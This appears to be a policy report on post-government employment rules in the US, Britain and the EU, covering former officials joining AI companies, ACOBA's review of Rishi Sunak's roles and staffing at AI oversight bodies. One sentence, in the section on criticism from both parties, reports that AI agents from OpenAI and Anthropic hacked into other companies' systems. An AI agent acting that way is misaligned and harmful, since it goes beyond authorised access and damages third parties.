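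Trump's 2017 pledge used a broader definition of lobbying that includes preparing for meetings, so it could cover people who advise lobbyists without contacting officials. But it exempted communications about rulemaking, licensing, adjudication and law enforcement, which make up much of the work of a commission like the FCC. After section 207's one-year ban ended, a former FCC commissioner could have argued a client's case in a rulemaking without breaking the five-year promise.

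### How presidents released their own appointees

Clinton signed the White House's *Revocation of Executive Order 12834* (2000) about three weeks before he left office. According to Government Executive's *Clinton lifts lobbying restrictions on appointees* (2001), the official explanation was that the pledge had "served its purpose". The revocation covered both former and current officials, so how long the five-year ban actually lasted depended on when someone left government.

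| Clinton appointee left in | Promised not to lobby the former agency until | Free to do so from | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1995 | January 2000 | January 2000 | 5 years |
| January 1997 | January 2002 | January 2001 | 4 years |
| January 1999 | January 2004 | January 2001 | 2 years |
| January 2001 | January 2006 | January 2002 | 1 year, under section 207 |

The appointees who stayed to the end had the most recent contacts and the shortest wait, but those contacts were less useful because many of their old colleagues left with them.

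Trump revoked his own ethics pledge on his last full day in office. Officials who left with him in January 2021 had promised not to lobby their former agencies until 2026, but section 207 barred senior officials from contacting those agencies for only a year.

A departing president has an incentive to revoke an ethics pledge, because revocation helps loyal staff just as they need new jobs and leaves the next administration to deal with the lobbying. Appointees can see this incentive too, and a long ban can reduce leniency only if they expect it to last. After 2001, they had good reason to doubt that a five-year ban would last the full five years.

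Researchers could also use revocations to test the pledges' effect, though nobody is known to have done so. They could check whether former Clinton appointees became more likely to register as lobbyists after January 2001, compared with officials whose promised bans had already ended. A jump would show that the pledge had kept some appointees from lobbying, but not that it had changed how they regulated.

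### Evidence from share prices

*Measuring the Effects of Post-Government-Employment Restrictions* (Gely and Zardkoohi, 2001) examined whether Clinton's rules affected stock returns. Firms linked to members of his cabinet had lower returns than firms linked to earlier cabinets. If investors value a firm's ties to a cabinet member partly because that person could later lobby for the firm, a five-year lobbying ban should make those ties less valuable.

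This evidence is only suggestive, because Clinton's cabinet differed from earlier ones in more than its pledge. Clinton belonged to a different party than the previous two presidents, the economy was different, and his cabinet members may have had ties to different kinds of firms. A cabinet also has few members, so a handful of companies could account for the result.

Share prices also reflect what investors expect a firm to gain, which may not be a favour from a regulator. A firm could benefit from a friend in the cabinet while that person was in office, and the pledge did not limit this. For officials who left after January 1996, Clinton's ban lasted less than the five years investors may have expected.

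### What applies in 2026

On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Biden's ethics pledge in an order that also revoked orders on subjects such as COVID-19 and climate policy (Federal Register, 2025). Headley (2026) reported in February, in *Moving away from his promise, Trump lets “revolving door” restrictions lapse*, that Trump had not replaced the pledge. As of August 2026, the Office of Government Ethics' list of advisories included no guidance on a new pledge.

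Section 207 is therefore the main restriction on appointees who leave in 2026. Senior officials are generally subject to the one-year ban, but the highest-ranking group, which includes cabinet members, is subject to a two-year ban that also covers contact with other top officials across the executive branch.

In a 2023 campaign video, Trump said he would work to ban federal officials from taking jobs at the companies they regulate. Such a ban would have been much stricter than any of the four pledges.

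The revocation also affected people who had just left the Biden administration. An appointee who left on January 20, 2025 had promised not to lobby senior officials until January 2027. That promise probably won't be enforced, because the procedure for enforcing it was part of the revoked order, though a lawyer might argue that the signed promise is still binding.

### How many officials have joined AI companies

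The best-known count, the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), had identified more than 100 former senior Biden officials at AI companies or on their boards by August 2026. The project's staff searched for former executive branch employees at these companies, judged their seniority from their titles and duties, and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records.

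Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) gives figures for four companies.

| Company | Former senior Biden officials | Where they had worked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 | The White House and the Commerce, Defense, Justice and Treasury departments, among others |
| Anthropic | 14 | The White House and the Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and State departments |
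| Meta | 9 | The White House and the State Department |
| Palantir | 3 | The departments of Defense and Homeland Security, for the two it names |

These four companies account for fewer than half of the people in the count. The rest work for other organisations that the group includes in the AI industry, such as chipmakers, defence contractors, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and investment firms that back AI start-ups. Someone at a venture capital firm may have much less interest in AI regulation than someone on OpenAI's policy team.

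The Revolving Door Project is a campaign group that wants a future Democratic administration not to give senior posts to the people it counted, so its list covers only one party's officials. This doesn't make the count wrong, but the total is probably too low because targeted searches miss people who keep a low profile.

The count can't show whether AI companies hire an unusual number of officials. A president fills roughly 4,000 political posts, so 100 people would be a small share even if all of them had been political appointees. The group gives no comparable figure for banks or drug companies, or for earlier administrations. Appointees also have to find new jobs when the other party wins the White House, and in January 2025 AI was one of the fastest-growing industries.

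Officials from the Trump administrations have made similar moves. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, was due to join OpenAI on July 6, 2026. In October, the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社, 2026) reported in *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* that OpenAI had hired at least three former Trump officials and that Anthropic had appointed at least two during the year.

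| Person | Government job | AI company job |
|---|---|---|
| Dean Ball | Senior AI adviser, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Head of the Strategic Futures team, OpenAI |
| Thomas Lind | AI policy, Office of the National Cyber Director | Cybersecurity and strategic risk, OpenAI |
| Sihao Huang | Head of the AI team, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Head of frontier compute strategy, Anthropic |
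| Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term | Board member, Anthropic |

Liddell's case is the simplest legally. Even if Trump had never revoked his first pledge, its five-year lobbying ban would have ended by January 2026, a month before Liddell joined Anthropic's board.

### What three former officials could still do

Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden. By July 2025 he was Anthropic's head of national security, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Cracking the Code* (2025). If he left government when Biden did, and his pay was above the section 207 threshold, he couldn't contact the White House for Anthropic until January 2026. He could still explain to Anthropic how the council made decisions, prepare colleagues for a meeting there, and contact the Commerce or Defense departments himself.

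Biden's pledge would have restricted him much more. For the first year he could not have helped colleagues lobby the White House, and until January 2027 he could not have lobbied senior officials anywhere in the executive branch. Trump removed both limits when he revoked the pledge on the day the Biden administration ended.

Dean Ball worked on policy for the whole AI industry, and Section 207's bans on switching sides would not normally cover something as general as the AI Action Plan. If his pay was high enough, the one-year ban would have kept him from contacting the White House for OpenAI. But his team at OpenAI studies the risks of advanced AI, its effects on jobs, and how AI companies and governments should work together. He could do most of this work without contacting former colleagues, and from his first day he could share what he knew about the administration's priorities.

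**Morgan Dwyer** had more direct power over companies. The Revolving Door Project reports that Dwyer helped build a $39 billion investment portfolio at the Commerce Department's CHIPS Program Office, which subsidises US chip factories, and sat on its investment committee. Dwyer later joined OpenAI. Each subsidy is a specific matter with a named recipient, so Dwyer can never represent anyone before the government on an award Dwyer worked on personally and substantially. But OpenAI mainly buys chips, and Dwyer can advise it on the chip industry and on how the government chooses projects, as long as the advice reveals no confidential information. The permanent ban would not cover a new application by OpenAI, because that would be a separate matter.

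The one-year ban matters more for people whose new job is to deal with the government. Katrina Mulligan, a former senior Defense Department official, leads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer, who held senior posts at the Department of Homeland Security, runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies. Such a hire is much less useful for the first year if the ban covers the agency that the company most wants to sell to.

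### Advisers and officials with power over companies

Most of the officials in these examples were advisers who could recommend a policy but could not fine a company, block its merger or approve its product. The Revolving Door Project's discussion of the four companies names 13 former Biden officials, none of them from the FTC or the FCC. The studies of patent examiners and SEC lawyers measure decisions about particular applications and cases, so their evidence applies only loosely to these officials.

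Advisers' influence is harder to trace. Several agencies and White House offices may revise a plan before the president approves it, so even someone who had read every draft might not know who was responsible for a lenient passage. As with other officials, a company may also hire an adviser because it already liked that person's views.

In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, an official makes a lenient decision that benefits a firm, and the firm later rewards the official with a job. This implicit bargain depends on the hiring being publicly visible, and the moves from the White House to AI companies have been very public. But a lenient national AI policy benefits every AI company, so each has a reason to leave the hiring to a competitor. This makes the bargain less likely for broad policy than for a decision that can benefit a single firm, such as a subsidy, a contract or an export licence.

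Government contracts would be the best place to look for an effect. A study like Emery and Faccio's, which linked contracts to the hiring of former regulators, could test whether an agency bought more from an AI company after the company hired one of its officials. It would have to account for the government's rapidly growing use of AI, which could raise sales at every AI company.

### Why companies hire them and why they go

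AI companies have practical reasons to want former officials. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have hired people with intelligence backgrounds to protect themselves from foreign spies. Counterintelligence experience is valuable for this work even if the person has no useful contacts in Washington.

Other hires are more plainly about government relations. Michelle Nie Duncan, a visiting fellow at the think tank Center for a New American Security, told reporters that AI companies know how many ways the administration can affect their business, including through purchasing and export controls. She said Anthropic's experience had taught the companies the benefits of a good relationship with the White House.

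Anthropic had a public dispute with the Defense Department in early 2026, when the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its Claude models. Anthropic sued in March and later held talks with the administration about a new model. The Daily Beast's *Donald Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job* suggests that the hiring of Harrison Fields, a former Trump aide, may have helped improve relations, but this is speculation. The company's connections also had clear limits. A federal appeals court upheld the label in September, even though Liddell had been on the board since February.

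The hires are also part of a much larger lobbying effort. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to the Revolving Door Project. Both companies supported national security work and faster permits for data centres, so former officials who know these subjects could help them with policy as well as sales.

Nie Duncan points to the chance to take part in what could be some of the largest stock market launches in history as a draw for officials. She also thinks that people who want to shape how the world governs AI may have more influence inside an AI company than in government. The Revolving Door Project acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out senior civil servants who had planned to stay, but argues that they could have found work outside AI or in jobs that don't involve government relations.

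Criticism comes from both parties. The Revolving Door Project thinks AI companies want looser rules and lucrative contracts, and are preparing for a Democratic return to power. Rozen and Alper reported that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained of "too cozy a relationship between the companies and the staff". He was explaining what he saw as a weak response after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies' systems. Neither critic identifies a decision that an official changed in the hope of getting a job.

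### When officials return to government

The Revolving Door Project worries mainly that former officials will return to government with an AI company's outlook, which post-employment restrictions cannot prevent. The Obama, Trump and Biden pledges also barred new appointees for two years from working on specific matters involving a recent employer.

Those rules lapsed when Biden's pledge ended. Trump issued no new pledge when he took office in 2025, as the Campaign Legal Center's *On Day One of His Presidency, Trump Ignored Yet Another Ethics Norm* notes. The group, which campaigns for stricter ethics rules, has since listed 21 former lobbyists in senior posts at agencies that oversee issues relevant to at least one of their former clients.

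Restoring the old rules would close only part of the gap. Suppose two people leave OpenAI for the White House. One was a registered lobbyist on AI policy, and the other advised the company on the same subject without registering. Under the White House's *Ethics Commitments by Executive Branch Appointees* (2017), the lobbyist would have to stay out of that whole issue area for two years. The adviser would have to avoid only specific matters involving OpenAI, and could start writing national AI policy immediately.

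Congress could write the pledges into law so that a departing president could not cancel them. In 2019 the House passed a bill that would have lengthened cooling-off periods and limited what former lobbyists could do in government, but the Senate did not take it up. The Congressional Research Service discusses another option, which is to bar appointees from certain paid jobs until the president's term ends. It warns that an appointee could get around such a ban by taking an unpaid advisory role with the promise of a salary later.

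## Permission systems in Britain and the European Union

Britain and the European Union institutions use permission systems, in which a reviewer judges each new job that senior people want to take within a certain period after leaving office. US federal law instead sets out in advance what former officials may not do.

Reviewers often attach conditions, which can go further than section 207. Former British ministers, for example, can't help a new employer bid for government contracts, even behind the scenes. But refusals are rare in the EU and exceptional under the British rules, and reviewers have few ways to check whether people comply. Britain has also had almost no penalty for breaking the conditions. No known study has tested whether either system changes how officials behave in office.

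### How the British rules work

Britain's Business Appointment Rules date from 1975, according to *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (Allott, 2026). They cover ministers, civil servants of every grade, and special advisers (ministers' political aides). Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) reviewed applications from ministers and the most senior officials.

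| Who is leaving | Reviewer until October 2025 | Reviewer now | How long the rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers | ACOBA | Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards | Two years |
| The two top civil service grades | ACOBA | Civil Service Commission | Two years |
| Lower grades | Their own department | Their own department | One to two years |

Departments handle the vast majority of applications themselves, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025). Most civil servants who apply are therefore asking their own employer for permission, and that employer may not want to upset a colleague or a supplier. In April 2026, the Commission announced that it had started its first audits of how departments make these decisions (*Advising on exits*, 2026).

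Former British ministers must apply before they accept any job, paid or unpaid. Under the *Business Appointment Rules for ministers* (2025), the reviewer considers whether the job could look like "a reward for past favours", whether the former minister knows competitors' trade secrets or unannounced policy, and whether the move could cause public concern for another reason. The reviewer must weigh these risks against the benefits of letting former ministers start a new career.

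Former Cabinet ministers normally have to wait at least three months before starting a job. The reviewer can extend this to two years after they left office or, exceptionally, advise that the job is unsuitable. Those who get approval must normally accept three standard conditions:

- They may never use or disclose privileged information from their time in office.
- For two years after leaving office, they may not lobby the government or use their contacts there to help their employer.
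- For the same two years, they may not work on bids for government contracts or funding.

The second condition is a representation ban that covers the whole government, not just the person's former department. The Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules* (2025) explains that a former minister may answer a factual question from an official, accept an invitation to a meeting or respond to a public consultation. But they may not request a meeting, make introductions or promote the company's position on their own initiative.

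The rules also address the consultancy loophole that De Chiara and Schwarz warn about. Former ministers who start a consultancy must seek advice on every new client. If they join an existing firm whose clients change often, the reviewer usually limits the subjects they can work on instead of advising on each client.

### Clegg, Cameron and the two-year limit

Facebook announced in October 2018 that it had hired Nick Clegg to lead its global affairs and communications, almost three and a half years after he left office as deputy prime minister in May 2015. Because so much time had passed, he didn't need approval and ACOBA could not set conditions. The Business Appointment Rules would have let him lobby British ministers for Facebook from his first day.

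The gap is so long that Clegg probably wasn't waiting for the rules to expire. The former prime minister David Cameron, by contrast, left office in July 2016 and began advising the finance company Greensill Capital in August 2018, a month after the two-year rules stopped applying to him. In 2020 he lobbied ministers and officials to give the company access to emergency loan schemes. A fixed time limit has the same weakness in a permission system as in a ban, because an employer can wait for it to end.

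### Sunak's roles at Microsoft and Anthropic

Rishi Sunak left office as prime minister in July 2024 and was still within the two-year period when he became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025. He said he would donate his pay from both companies to a charity he and his wife had founded.

Microsoft had closer ties to the government. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Microsoft role describes an agreement, signed after Sunak left office, on government purchases from the company worth about £9 billion over five years. As prime minister, Sunak had announced a £2.5 billion Microsoft investment in Britain. But his government passed a law that gave the competition regulator new powers over large technology companies, which could hurt Microsoft's cloud business.

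Sunak had fewer dealings with Anthropic. According to ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on his role there, he met its chief executive at a roundtable with other companies in May 2023, and may have come across the company at larger events. Anthropic signed its agreement with the government in February 2025, after he had left office. But he had made AI a priority, hosted the 2023 AI Safety Summit and set up the institute that tests advanced AI models.

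ACOBA concluded that neither job could reasonably be seen as a reward for his decisions in office. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, knew of no decision he had made about Anthropic specifically. It also thought he was unlikely to have been directly involved in departments' decisions on Microsoft contracts.

This approach is better suited to detecting favours to one company than to a whole industry. A prime minister who hoped for a job in AI could support policies that helped every AI company, and a reviewer would struggle to tell whether the motive was the job or a sincere belief in the technology. However, as with the US officials who worked on national AI policy, a company has less reason to reward a decision that also helps its competitors.

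ACOBA was more concerned about Sunak's access to government. It thought any approach from a former prime minister on behalf of these companies would look like lobbying, so it barred him from initiating any contact. It also limited his work to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and excluded advice on policies he had helped develop if this could reasonably look like a conflict of interest. The Cabinet Office had also suggested barring him from advising clients and investors he had dealt with as prime minister, but ACOBA did not make this a separate condition.

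The table applies the conditions to some hypothetical tasks at either company.

| Task | Until July 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain to executives how tension between the US and China might affect AI | Allowed | Allowed |
| Advise on a British AI policy he developed as prime minister | Forbidden if it could look like a conflict | Allowed |
| Help write a bid for a British government contract | Forbidden | Allowed |
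| Ask a minister to meet the company | Forbidden | No longer forbidden by the Business Appointment Rules, but a separate ban on paid lobbying applies to members of Parliament |
| Use confidential information from his time in office | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The two-year limits ran from the day he left office, so they restricted him for only about nine months after he started work. ACOBA argued that his knowledge had lost some of its value by October 2025, because the government had changed and AI was developing quickly. It accepted that some of what he knew might still be useful.

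Permitted work can also be hard to separate from forbidden work. For example, executives might ask Sunak how governments are likely to respond to a new AI model. The question is about geopolitics, but he could draw on discussions he had as prime minister. Only the people present would know whether his answer included anything confidential.

Both companies promised to keep Sunak's role separate from lobbying. Anthropic also told ACOBA that other senior staff would deal with the government and that it had set up internal procedures to ensure compliance. ACOBA's letters contain no plan for checking these promises. They require him to report when a job starts or changes, but not what he does in it.

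### A committee that could not punish

ACOBA could criticise people who broke the rules, but it could not fine them or make them give up a job. Mark Jenkinson, a former minister, took a job with the nuclear engineering company Nuvia in September 2024 without asking for advice. He apologised and said he did not remember receiving ACOBA's letter about the rules, according to Civil Service World's *Ex-ministers rapped over appointments failings*. Eric Pickles, who then chaired ACOBA, called this a "clear and unambiguous breach" and referred it to the Cabinet Office, along with breaches by two other former ministers. In its letter about Jenkinson, ACOBA told the Cabinet Office that no sanctions existed for breaking the rules.

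Official reviewers had already called for stronger rules. In 2021 the Committee on Standards in Public Life recommended making ACOBA's decisions legally binding, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. In 2022 a committee of MPs that had investigated the Greensill affair made many of the same recommendations. Pickles himself wanted "an enforceable system" with sanctions for the worst breaches, according to Civil Service World's *Pickles urges three immediate reforms to post-government jobs regulation*.

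The government closed ACOBA on October 13, 2025, and gave its work to the Independent Adviser and the Civil Service Commission (ACOBA, 2025). ACOBA's last chair, Isabel Doverty, warned that reorganisation alone would not be enough (Markson, 2025, *The end of Acoba*). She wanted simpler, stronger rules and more commitment from departments.

### What ACOBA's successors can do

The main new penalty is the loss of severance pay, which is worth three months' salary. According to the Institute for Government, the government now expects ministers who seriously breach the Ministerial Code to give it up. Personnel Today reports that former ministers who break the rules on jobs after office will have to repay it, though the prime minister decides whether a breach was serious enough.

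Losing severance pay is a weak deterrent for anyone with a lucrative offer. A Cabinet minister's severance is about £17,000, or roughly three weeks' pay in a job paying £300,000 a year. The other consequences are mostly reputational. The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards (2026), Sir Laurie Magnus, says he will write to former ministers who break the rules, will generally publish the letter, and may inform the prime minister.

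The Civil Service Commission also publishes letters about breaches. In June 2026 its head, Gisela Stuart, wrote to Samantha Harrison, a former interim permanent secretary at 10 Downing Street, about a breach involving her consultancy (Stuart, 2026, *Correspondence*). The new Ethics and Integrity Commission has a wider role in promoting standards, but it cannot investigate individual cases or take complaints, as the minister Thomas-Symonds (2025) told Parliament.

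The new system may be faster. Magnus considered 61 applications between October 13, 2025 and the end of March 2026. Under a new fast track, low-risk applications, such as those for unpaid work, took an average of 3.5 working days to reach a provisional decision, while the rest took 14.9 days. Donating the salary to charity does not make a job unpaid, so Sunak's roles would still have needed the full review.

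Magnus's annual report doesn't give the number of applications, out of 61, that he advised against. Outsiders can't work it out from his published letters either, because he normally publishes his advice only when someone takes or announces the job. A person who is refused and gives up the offer leaves no public record. The published letters therefore make the system look more permissive than it is, by an unknown amount.

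In July 2026, the Ethics and Integrity Commission recommended a public register of people and companies that seriously break the rules. It also asked the Cabinet Office to consider sanctions, including against employers. Penalizing employers could be more effective than penalizing individuals, since a company like Microsoft has a lot of government business to lose.

The commission worried, however, that legally enforceable rules could deter talented people from joining the government. It had heard evidence that enforcement would require criminal penalties. Spotlight on Corruption's *The lobbying review* (2026) replies that naming offenders is unlikely to deter them, and that the government arguably shouldn't hire people who are put off by fair and clear rules. Neither gives figures on how many people would be deterred from joining. There is also little evidence on how section 207's criminal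 penalties affect recruitment.

Other proposals would lengthen or widen the restrictions. Transparency International UK's list of reforms (2026) includes two that the government had not adopted. One is a two-year ban on joining companies for people who had significant, direct responsibility for relevant policy, regulation or contracts. The other would allow lobbying bans of up to five years.

The Civil Service Commission is reviewing the rules for officials. Its *BARs Policy Review* (2026) asked the public which sanctions or contractual obligations could make people comply, and said the review would finish by autumn. In November, the Institute for Government's *Modernising post-government employment rules is long overdue* still called for reform.

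### Commissioners and officials in the European Union

The European Commission proposes EU laws and enforces many of them, including competition and technology rules. Its political leaders, called commissioners, are subject to a code of conduct that the Commission revised in 2018. Its permanent officials are subject to the EU's Staff Regulations.

| Former role | Must report new jobs for | Limits on lobbying the Commission |
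|---|---|---|
| President | Three years | Three years, on matters from their former portfolio |
| Other commissioners | Two years | Two years, on matters from their former portfolio |
| Senior officials | Two years | Normally one year, on matters they were responsible for in their last three years |
| Other officials | Two years | Decided case by case |

If a commissioner's new job relates to their former portfolio, the Commission must consult an independent ethics committee before deciding. The Commission can forbid an official's new job or set conditions on it if the job relates to the official's last three years of work and could conflict with the institution's interests. If the Commission doesn't reply within 30 working days, the official can treat the job as approved.

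The EU has a stronger penalty for commissioners than Britain has for ministers. EU treaties require commissioners to behave with "integrity and discretion" after leaving office, and the Court of Justice can take away their pensions if they don't. In 1999 Martin Bangemann, the commissioner responsible for telecommunications, announced that he would join the Spanish telephone company Telefónica. EU governments took him to court but dropped the case after he agreed to delay the move. The threat seems to have worked, but this is an isolated case.

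The Commission refused fewer than 1% of requests from its staff in 2019, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group. Many jobs pose no conflict and, as with the FTC's clearance rule, the refusal rate leaves out people who never applied. But with so few refusals, the system depends almost entirely on the conditions attached to approvals.

Carles Esteva Mosso was a deputy head of the European Commission's competition department and had overseen its merger reviews. In 2021 he joined Latham & Watkins, a law firm that represents companies in merger cases. The usual one-year ban for senior officials restricts lobbying and advocacy aimed at former colleagues. By itself, it doesn't stop a former official from explaining to clients how the department assesses a merger.

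### Neelie Kroes and Uber

Neelie Kroes was the EU's competition commissioner from 2004 to 2010 and then led its digital policy until the end of October 2014. Commissioners at that time had to seek approval for new jobs during the 18 months after they left office. In May 2016, just after this period ended, Uber announced that Kroes had joined its public policy advisory board.

In July 2022, the Guardian and other news organisations published leaked Uber documents showing that Kroes had asked to join the board before the 18 months were over and that the Commission had refused. Messages between Uber staff suggested that she had nevertheless contacted Dutch ministers and officials to help the company during the waiting period, although the announcement had suggested that she waited as the rules required. After a raid on Uber's Amsterdam office in 2015, staff described her efforts to get the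 authorities to back off. Kroes denied having any formal or informal role at Uber before May 2016.

The messages are accounts by Uber employees, who might have exaggerated her help. If the messages are accurate, the refusal delayed her official appointment but not her influence. The Commission's lobbying ban also would not have covered much of this help, because it applied to contact with the Commission, not with national governments. National governments mattered to Uber because they and local authorities set most taxi rules.

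The Commission refused the request, but it had no reliable way to learn about private calls and messages. The public found out six years later, and only because of a leak.

### What the Ombudsman found

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions but can't force them to change their decisions. In 2018 the Ombudsman criticised how the Commission handled the case of its former president José Manuel Barroso, who joined the bank Goldman Sachs about two months after his 18-month cooling-off period ended. Barroso had told the Commission that he would not lobby for the bank, but in 2017 he met a serving commissioner. The Ombudsman said the Commission should have sent the case back to its ethics committee.

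The Ombudsman reached a firmer conclusion about the European Banking Authority, an EU agency that writes rules for banks. The agency had conditionally allowed its executive director, Adam Farkas, to lead a financial industry lobby group in 2020. The Ombudsman found that the agency should have forbidden the move because the conditions could not adequately address the risks.

A broader inquiry into the Commission's own staff, which ended in 2022, examined 100 decisions. The Ombudsman found that the Commission was reluctant to forbid jobs even temporarily, and that it had limited ability to monitor the conditions it set instead. She wanted it to forbid a job temporarily if it couldn't monitor or enforce suitable conditions. She also suggested approving jobs only if the new employer published the conditions on its website. Competitors, journalists and officials would then know what the person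 had promised and could report a breach.

### Do these systems change conduct in office?

There is no good evidence on whether permission systems reduce industry influence. The comparisons that researchers have used to test US restrictions are harder to make in Britain, where the rules have covered every minister for decades. The EU extended the cooling-off period for commissioners in 2018, but there are too few commissioners for a reliable before-and-after study.

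A permission system could in theory discourage leniency better than a fixed ban, because the reviewer can look at what an official did for a company and refuse the job if it looks like a reward. This resembles De Chiara and Schwarz's conditional ban. But the review will deter officials only if a refusal is reasonably likely.

Suppose an industry job would pay an official €100,000 a year more than government work for ten years, and a refusal would cost them the first two years of that gain, or €200,000. If the chance of refusal is 1%, the expected loss is only €2,000 out of a total gain of €1 million. An official who had done the company an obvious favour would face a higher risk of refusal. But a subtle favour, such as not opening an investigation, might leave no record for the reviewer to find.

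Conditions can reduce an official's value to a new employer only if the official complies with them. British records would reveal few breaches. Spotlight on Corruption points out that special advisers have to declare only their meetings with media executives, and that government records leave out WhatsApp messages. The lobbying register covers only consultant lobbyists, who make up about 4% of all lobbyists, so a former minister who lobbied for an employer would not normally appear on it.

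The Ethics and Integrity Commission has recommended closing most of these gaps. If the government closes them, reviewers could check records of who contacted the government for the names of former ministers and officials. This could reveal forbidden lobbying, but not forbidden advice given inside a company.

### A former Meta lobbyist at Ireland's privacy regulator

None of these rules apply when someone moves from industry into a regulator. In September 2025, the Irish government named Niamh Sweeney as one of the three heads of its Data Protection Commission. Sweeney had been a senior lobbyist for Facebook and WhatsApp, both owned by Meta. The appointment matters beyond Ireland because Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish regulator leads most EU privacy cases against it. In 2023 the commission fined Meta €1.2 billion.

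The government defended the appointment by saying that Sweeney had been chosen through an open competition run by the state's independent recruitment service. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, complained to the European Commission in October 2025. It argued that the appointment undermined the independence that EU law requires of privacy regulators, and that Ireland's selection process lacked safeguards against conflicts of interest.

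The government's defence doesn't address the concern in the complaint. An open competition can show that Sweeney was well qualified and wasn't simply handed the job, but it can't show that she will judge her former employer as strictly as other companies. The complaint doesn't show that she will be lenient either, and a former lobbyist may know better than most where a company's arguments are weak.

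The bias that Kubic and colleagues found among SEC accountants gives some reason for caution. But those accountants were checking work by their old firm, whereas Sweeney had worked in public policy. She had also left Meta more than two years before her appointment, so a two-year recusal rule like the one in past US ethics pledges would not have applied to her.

Ireland could instead keep her out of Meta cases for longer and leave them to the other two commissioners. This would keep her out of investigations of the company, but not out of general guidance on issues such as the use of personal data to train AI, which affects Meta and its competitors. If she also had to stay out of that work, the regulator would lose much of the industry knowledge she could bring.

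## AI oversight bodies and the cost of losing expertise

The risk of losing industry knowledge is probably greatest at the bodies that oversee advanced AI, because they recruit from a small pool of people whom AI companies also want. How much a restriction affects these people depends mostly on their next job. A representation ban barely affects an engineer who leaves government to do research, so it causes little loss of expertise and prevents little leniency. An employment ban could prevent more leniency but would be a much greater burden on recruits. No known study has measured how either ban affects expertise or leniency at an AI oversight body.

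### Three bodies with different powers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2026 the government renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work.

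Neither body can order a company to do anything, and companies submit their models voluntarily. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, also evaluates models, but it regulates AI across the EU too (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*). An AI Office official can therefore do more for a company than a CAISI engineer can. The official might decide not to pursue a breach of the law, while the engineer can only test a model leniently or write a mild report.

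Even a harsh report from CAISI may change little now. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in 2026. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but senior political figures and business leaders fought over the decision, and the test results apparently had little influence on it.

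CAISI is also small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer includes a temporary loan that brings the total to about $15 million, and reports that the UK institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80–90 million.

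IFP, a US think tank, estimates that one technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing, so CAISI probably has a few dozen staff. Araujo and colleagues put CAISI's staff at around a dozen in 2024. UK AISI, the British institute, says it has more than 100 technical staff.

### Pay and recruitment

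CAISI offered $121,785 to $197,200 for a technical post in February 2026, according to NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026). The UK institute pays technical staff a special allowance. Jobijoba's *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, a copy of a 2025 job advertisement, lists total pay of £65,000 to £145,000, with the allowance making up more than half of the total at the top level.

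Leading AI companies can pay far more than the federal government, often partly in shares. The Institute for Progress thinks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would need to exceed the normal federal pay cap to compete with them for senior researchers. In one job notice, NIST used a faster hiring procedure because it had a "severe shortage of candidates".

NIST's *Careers at CAISI* showed on September 30, 2026 that none of the center's six teams was hiring. A lighter post-employment restriction can't bring in engineers if there are no vacancies. NIST has also lost staff for reasons unrelated to limits on later jobs. CyberScoop reports that the agency has lost more than 700 positions since Trump returned to office, largely through resignations and voluntary departure schemes. Its information technology laboratory, which is separate from CAISI, lost about 89 people, nearly a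 quarter of its staff, and has 289 left.

### Moves between AI companies and oversight bodies

Several people who have led technical work at these bodies came from AI companies. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team. The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

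The UK institute's record suggests that such people can still be tough testers. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, and none that CAISI found. But the UK institute's larger budget could explain the difference, and the documentation doesn't show how many vulnerabilities the institute missed.

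Moves from government to AI companies are harder to count. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, joined Anthropic in 2025 to lead work on socially beneficial uses of AI, a job that may require little contact with NIST. ABC News reports that CAISI has lost other staff, but there is no known count of how many went to AI companies.

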